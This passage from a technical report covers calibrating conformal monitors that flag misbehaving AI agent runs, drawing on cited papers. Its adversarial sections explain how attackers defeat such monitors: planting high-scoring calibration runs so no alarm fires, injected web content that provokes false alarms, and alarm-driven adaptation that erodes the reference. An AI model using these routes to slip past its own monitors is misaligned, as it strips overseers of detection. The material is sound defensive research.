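The company may prefer to keep its threshold fixed and find out when it stops working. The test martingales described earlier react to any change in the order of the scores, including harmless ones. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet specifically against the claim that the error rate is at most some limit ε. For a monitor, the wealth starts at 1, and each benign run multiplies it by

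1 + *b*(*z* − ε)

where *z* is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and the size of the bet, *b*, may depend only on earlier runs. With ε = 5% and *b* = 1, a false alarm multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and a quiet run by 0.95. If each benign run has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, given everything that came before, the expected wealth never grows. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The runs don't have to be exchangeable.

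The wealth typically takes roughly 150 benign runs to reach 20 if the false alarm rate doubles to 10%, and about 50 if the rate triples. As with the earlier martingales, a late change can take longer to detect.

An unlucky calibration set can put the true false alarm rate above 5% from the start, so a test with ε = 5% could correctly report a violation even though nothing has shifted. To make this less likely, the engineers could use a high-confidence threshold or test against a higher limit, such as 10%.

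Timans and colleagues also run the test on many thresholds in parallel and keep a list of those it hasn't ruled out. They warn that the guarantee holds for each threshold over time, but not if an operator keeps switching to whichever one looks best. The test assumes the true outcome becomes known after each decision, so the company again has to review its alarms.

### Recalibrating after a change

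When a change is planned, such as a new model or prompt, the company can recalibrate before the false alarm rate rises. The work required depends on what has changed. If the engineers revise only the monitor's prompt, the old runs still represent what the agent does. The engineers can then rescore the benign runs and set a new threshold without rereading them, provided they didn't use those runs to choose the new prompt.

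If the agent gets a new model or prompt, its old runs may no longer be representative. Before release, engineers can have the new version repeat a random sample of past tasks, then read the results and calibrate the monitor on the benign ones. This works if future tasks resemble past ones and the test environment resembles the real one.

Each recalibration takes at least 59 benign runs to meet a 5% false alarm limit with 95% confidence. A company that changes its agent every week would need 3,068 runs a year. To be 95% confident that all 52 thresholds meet the limit, it would need 136 runs each time, or 7,072 a year. Releasing changes in monthly batches would cut the annual total to 1,284.

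The old runs can still serve as the extra data in Bashari and colleagues' method for synthetic examples, which limits the false alarm rate even if those data are misleading. Until the engineers have read enough new runs, the company can send alarms to reviewers instead of letting the alarms block the agent. The reviewers' verdicts then show how many alarms were false, though the engineers still need a random sample of all runs for the next calibration set.

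## Adversarial traffic

Changes in traffic are harder to handle when an attacker chooses them with the monitor in mind. The attacker may even know the scorer and the threshold. What the attacker controls determines which guarantees still hold.

| What the attacker controls | Limit on false alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful runs | Stands | No guarantee |
| Content that reaches benign runs | Stands for changes of a limited size, if the threshold is raised | Falls, because the threshold is higher |
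| Some of the calibration runs | Slightly weaker after additions, much weaker after removals | Can fall to zero |
| Traffic that reacts to earlier alarms | At best a long-run limit, with an adaptive level | No guarantee, and provoked alarms can reduce it |

### Harmful runs only

If an attacker steals an employee's login and uses it only for harmful requests, the limit on the false alarm rate still holds, even if the attacker knows the threshold. The limit applies only to benign runs, and the attacker hasn't changed those or the calibration set.

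The guarantee on false alarms does not extend to detection. If the threshold is 0.72 and every run by the attacker scores 0.70, the monitor misses them all and its false alarm rate stays the same. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that CURA is robust to adversarial attacks.

The company's response to an alarm can matter as much as the monitor's detection rate. Suppose the monitor detects each harmful attempt with probability 90%, independently of the others. If an alarm only blocks the run, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one attempt through. If the first alarm suspends the account, the chance falls to 10%, because the first attempt has to succeed. But a false alarm then locks out an employee, so the company should count false alarms per account, for example by applying the rank rule to the highest score in each benign account over a month.

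### Content inside benign runs

An attacker without an account may still be able to put malicious instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads during an employee's task. If the agent ignores them, the run is benign, but the text may still cause the monitor to raise a false alarm.

The rank rule doesn't cover benign runs that an attacker has influenced, because they differ from the calibration runs. If the attacker can influence a share *w* of benign runs, the α + *d* bound for distribution shift still applies, with *d* at most *w*. With α = 1% and *w* = 10%, the false alarm rate is at most 11%.

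One remedy is to calibrate on benign runs that contain hostile content. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested this with language models that classify network traffic. It guaranteed that a list of possible labels includes the right one, but the argument also works for false alarms. If the same random process alters the calibration examples and the new ones, they are exchangeable and the ordinary rule applies. The company could insert known attack texts into a random sample of past tasks, run the agent again, and calibrate on the runs in which the agent ignored the attacks.

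This protects only against attackers who behave like the simulated ones. When Li's attacker could query the model and optimize against its scores, the share of lists that included the right label fell by up to 19 percentage points.

Li's other defense removes every feature that the attacker can change, along with everything computed from those features. The attacker then can't change the score, so the guarantee holds exactly. None of 180 attack attempts on three language models changed the remaining features, but removing the others lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. This defense would leave a monitor of AI agents with little to score, because almost anything an agent does after reading a malicious page may depend on that page.

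### Raising the threshold for the worst permitted change

In 2022, Gendler and colleagues introduced a version of conformal prediction that remains valid when inputs are altered within a stated limit. Let *M* be the most that a permitted change can raise any run's score. The operator calibrates on clean runs as usual and then raises the threshold by *M*. If an altered benign run scores above the new threshold, its original version must have scored above the old one, which happens with probability at most α. The bound of α on the false alarm rate therefore holds for every permitted change, even if the attacker knows the monitor perfectly.

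If *M* is 0.10, the company's threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.82. The monitor then misses misbehaving runs that score between the two values, even when nobody has tampered with them. If the attacker can also lower the scores of misbehaving runs by 0.10, the monitor is certain to catch only those that would have scored above 0.92 without interference. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same step to a high-confidence threshold, which would raise the company's threshold for 95% confidence from 0.84 to 0.94.

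Finding *M* is the hard part, because a tiny change to the input can make a neural network's score jump. Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which replaces the score with its average over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that, on a suitable scale, a change of size *r* moves the smoothed score by at most *r*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise makes *M* smaller but also makes benign and misbehaving runs harder to tell apart.

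The original guarantee turned out to be invalid in practice, because it ignored the error from estimating the average with a limited number of noisy copies. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often produces trivial prediction sets. For a monitor, the equivalent is a threshold so high that it never raises an alarm. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* avoids smoothing by using software that computes provable limits on a network's output. This requires access to the network's internals and usually works only for smaller models, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

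Smoothing can take around 2,000 passes through the model for each input, far too many for a monitor that checks every command. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces the computation by using one robustness certificate instead of one for each example. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input, but its guarantee holds only on average and doesn't ensure that every correct result stays correct after an alteration. An average guarantee is enough to limit the average false alarm rate.

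Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the single-copy approach to conformal risk control. A monitor could use it by adding noise once to each run, both in calibration and in use, and calibrating at a stricter level. Suppose noisy copies of a benign run raise an alarm with probability *p*. After a change of size *r*, that probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This curve is concave, so the same limit applies to the average over all benign runs. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α after any permitted change, the engineers calibrate at the level Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − *r*/σ). For α = 5%, this gives:

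| Permitted change (*r*/σ) | Calibration level | Minimum benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 19 |
| 0.25 | 2.9% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 1 | 0.41% | 244 |
| 2 | 0.013% | About 7,500 |

This formula suits inputs to which normally distributed noise can be added, such as images or sensor readings. For text, the noise consists of random edits, and *r* is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Their guarantee limits how often a low-compute check approves an input whose predicted topic an attacker has changed. The full certificate covered 89% of articles against one inserted token but only 15% against five. The low-compute check approved 71% for one token and 5% for five.

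A malicious instruction on a web page is usually much longer than five tokens, so guarantees of this size have little relevance to agents that browse the web. Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume that the adversary can alter inputs but doesn't control which clean inputs arrive.

### Limiting the effect of an undetected attack

A monitor can sometimes limit the damage from attacks it misses. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for language model agents that schedule maintenance. In its main tests, a neural network used sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles a simulated jet engine had left, and the agent decided how urgently the engine needed work. An attacker could tamper with the readings.

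An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. ConfGuard compares each new prediction of remaining life with the value implied by the engine's earlier accepted predictions, and passes the case to a human if the difference is above a threshold. If the earlier predictions imply that 40 cycles are left and the threshold is 20, an attacker trying to make a failing engine look healthy can raise the prediction to at most 60 without an alarm.

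This limit exists because the score measures the quantity the attacker wants to change. The harm a coding agent can do rarely has such a natural measure. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar physical rule to protect a city's pedestrian counters. The rule is that people who enter a street junction must also leave it. It reduced the worst undetected distortion by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of them.

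ConfGuard's threshold is set by conformal risk control, with each whole engine as one example. The loss is the share of an untampered engine's predictions that the monitor passes to a human. Rejected predictions don't join the engine's history, so a higher threshold changes later scores and can occasionally lead to more alarms. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore assign each threshold the highest loss found at that threshold or any higher one, so that the adjusted loss can't increase as the threshold rises.

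With a 5% limit, the monitor sent 2.7% of untampered predictions to a human. It did much worse when calibrated on single predictions instead of whole engines. One version calibrated this way, which looked back at only five earlier predictions, sent 14%.

A 1% limit on the false alarm rate requires at least 99 calibration engines. Arunkumar and colleagues had 100 test engines and calibrated on one half at a time, so each calibration set held only 50 and the monitor could never raise an alarm at the 1% limit.

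The experiments also compared ConfGuard with three other defenses. An attack succeeded if it made a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance. The fixed attack did not account for the defense, while the adaptive attacker knew the defense's threshold and tampered with a single prediction.

| Defense | Untampered predictions passed to a human | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
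|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector on sensor readings | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Training on attacked readings | Not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Conformal threshold on disagreement between networks | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| ConfGuard | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector stopped every fixed attack but only about half of the adaptive ones. The disagreement threshold kept false alarms within its 5% limit on untampered data but stopped almost no adaptive attacks. An operator who had tested only fixed attacks would have chosen the wrong defense.

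ConfGuard also checks the agent's decision about urgency against a fixed rule. This check reduced the success rate of malicious text aimed at that decision from 29% to 0%, but it doesn't protect other parts of a work order, such as part numbers. Attacks on those succeeded 16% of the time with ConfGuard and 18% without it.

An attacker who wants disruption can provoke alarms instead. Tampering designed to do this made ConfGuard pass 96.1% of cases to humans. This does not violate the 5% limit, which covers only untampered engines. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high alarm rate as evidence of an attack and limiting how many alarms each machine can send to humans, but they tested neither idea. The betting test in the previous section, which checks for a false alarm rate above a stated limit, could be the basis for detecting unusually high rates.

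### Planted and missing calibration runs

An attacker who reaches the calibration data can do damage before the monitor starts. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues calibrate on a period they assume was free of attacks, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify this.

Suppose *m* planted runs join *n* clean ones, and the threshold is the *k*-th largest of all the scores. Adding scores to a set never lowers its *k*-th largest value, so the threshold is at least the *k*-th largest clean score. A new benign run exceeds it with probability at most

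*k*/(*n* + 1)

If an attacker plants two of the company's 99 runs and the threshold is the fifth largest score, the limit on the false alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5/98, or about 5.1%.

Planted runs with high scores threaten detection much more. If *m* is below *k*, the threshold can't be higher than the (*k* − *m*)-th largest clean score. Once *m* reaches *k*, the *k* highest scores may all come from planted runs, and the attacker can then set the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm.

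Replacing clean runs does more harm to the false alarm rate. Suppose the attacker can pick any *m* of *n* clean runs and replace them. At most *k* − 1 scores in the final set are above the threshold, and at most *m* clean scores that were above it are missing. So at most *k* + *m* − 1 of the original scores are above the threshold, which must be at least the (*k* + *m*)-th largest of them. The false alarm rate is therefore at most

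(*k* + *m*)/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of clean runs before the replacement. The table shows both cases for a final set of 99 runs with *k* = 5.

| Attacker's runs | False alarm limit if added | Highest possible threshold if added | False alarm limit if they replace clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | Fifth largest clean score | 5% |
| 2 | 5.1% | Third largest clean score | 7% |
| 4 | 5.2% | Largest clean score | 9% |
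| 5 | 5.3% | None | 10% |
| 10 | 5.6% | None | 15% |

A strict limit on false alarms makes the threshold easier for an attacker to control. With 99 runs and a 1% limit, *k* is 1, so a single planted run can stop the monitor from raising alarms. In general, the attacker needs to control roughly a share α of the calibration set. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives the worst possible thresholds for large calibration sets in which a share δ, smaller than α, is arbitrary. These thresholds put the false alarm rate between (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and α/(1 − δ). With α = 5% and δ = 2%, the rate is between 3.1% and 5.1%. As δ approaches 5%, the lower end approaches zero, and the detection rate may too.

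The engineers can prepare for up to *m* tampered runs by choosing a higher threshold. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, *k* + *m* must be at most α(*n* + 1). To keep the threshold from rising above every clean score, *k* must be greater than *m*. Both conditions together require at least (2*m* + 1)/α − 1 runs. With its 99 runs and a 5% limit, the company can tolerate two tampered runs if it uses the third largest score, 0.79, as its threshold. Tolerating ten would require 419 runs.

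### Cleaning the calibration set

Accidental contamination usually lowers the false alarm rate, because misbehaving runs tend to score high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* proves that with *n* clean examples and *m* anomalies, the false alarm rate is at most

α − *m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 − α − *F*)

where *F* is the expected share of the anomalies that score at or below the threshold. With 97 clean runs, two anomalies and α = 5%, the limit is 3.1% if both anomalies score above the threshold and 5.1% if neither does.

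The paper tested several ways of cleaning the calibration data on six image datasets, with a 1% limit on false alarms. In the table, 5% of the calibration examples were anomalies, and detection is shown relative to detection when those anomalies are left in.

| Calibration set | False alarm rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Highest-scoring 5% removed without checking | 3.6% | 4.2 |
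| 50 highest-scoring examples checked by hand, anomalies removed | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Only the benign examples among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0 |
| All anomalies removed | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Removing the highest-scoring examples without checking them also removed benign ones, and the false alarm rate rose to more than three times the limit. Checking 50 high-scoring examples by hand recovered most of the lost detection. Checking 50 random examples and discarding all the others left too few for the monitor to raise any alarm at a 1% level.

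The company could check its highest-scoring calibration runs in the same way. This would expose misbehavior that reviewers had missed. However, an attacker can also submit odd but harmless requests, and an honest reviewer would keep those. Limiting how many calibration runs can come from one account or outside source would reduce this risk.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, split the calibration data into separate groups, calibrate on each one and combine the results by voting, so adding or removing one example affects only one group. In a test with 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups, the model produced lists of possible labels that were meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. For more than 93% of the lists, they could guarantee that four tampered images would not remove a label. Each group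 needs at least 1/α − 1 examples, where α is the error level, so 22 groups need at least 198 examples for a 10% error level.

Voting adds little for a monitor with a single score, because a majority vote is the same as using the median of the groups' thresholds. Suppose the company splits its 99 runs into five groups and uses the highest score in each as that group's threshold. An attacker could then control the median by planting one run in each of three groups, but would need five planted runs to control the ordinary threshold, which is the fifth largest score of all 99.

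Voting can help more if an attacker tampers with the training data, which may change the score of every run. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combined their votes into a score. They guaranteed that tampering with four training images would remove labels from at most 34% of the lists. But the lists contained 3.2 labels on average, compared with 0.9 in the test that used an ordinary classifier.

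### Traffic that responds to alarms

Attackers who can tell when the monitor raises an alarm can change their behavior in response. The limit on false alarms still holds if they change only their own harmful runs and the company keeps its threshold fixed, but it can fail once benign runs depend on earlier alarms.

Suppose each of two benign runs has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. An attacker waits for the first run and, if it raises no alarm, plants content that is certain to trigger one in the second. The probability that only the second run raises an alarm is now 95%, while the probability that only the first does is at most 5%. These probabilities would be equal if the runs were exchangeable. Ordinary users can also break exchangeability, to a lesser degree, if they word their requests differently after a false alarm.

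If a monitor learns from recent traffic, a long enough attack can also shift the reference the monitor uses to judge later predictions. ConfGuard has this weakness because it adds each accepted prediction to the engine's history. The table shows what a persistent attacker could achieve against the version of ConfGuard that looks back at five earlier predictions.

| Limit on false alarms | Threshold in cycles | Untampered predictions passed to a human | Healthy cases in which the attack succeeds |
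|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 18.2 | 3.0% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 15.2 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 10.8 | 16.5% | 77.5% |

Allowing many more false alarms barely reduced the attacker's success. Looking back at 30 predictions helped more, cutting the success rate at the 5% limit to 63.8%. Updating the reference only during inspections, held every 25 cycles, cut it further, to 48.0%. When inspections were held every 50 cycles, the success rate rose to 65.5% because the reference was often out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a full solution needs a reference that the attacker can't influence.

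The company should therefore not add runs to its calibration set just because they raised no alarm. Laxhammar and Falkman's early ship detector added routes on that basis.

Adaptive conformal inference limits false alarms even when an attacker chooses each run after seeing all earlier alarms, because its long-run bound holds for any sequence of runs. The previous section's limit of 61 false alarms in the first 1,000 benign runs therefore still applies, provided reviewers correctly identify which alarms are false.

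The method makes the monitor less sensitive after each false alarm. An attacker who provoked nine false alarms in a row would lower the monitor's significance level from 5% to about 0.7%. With 99 calibration runs, no p-value can be below 1%, so the monitor couldn't raise another alarm until 11 more benign runs had raised the level back to 1%. It would miss any misbehavior in the meantime.

The company could, for example, stop the level from falling below 2%. The monitor would keep working, but an attacker could go on provoking false alarms, so the long-run limit would no longer hold. If an attacker can make a benign run score as high as a misbehaving one, no threshold can resolve this conflict, because the monitor must raise an alarm on both runs or on neither.

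Setting separate levels for different sources of content can at least contain the damage. If one website provokes false alarms, the monitor becomes less sensitive only in runs that read pages from that site. But each source then has its own long-run limit, with its own allowance of up to 11 false alarms beyond the 5% target. These allowances add up, so the company should use only a few groups.
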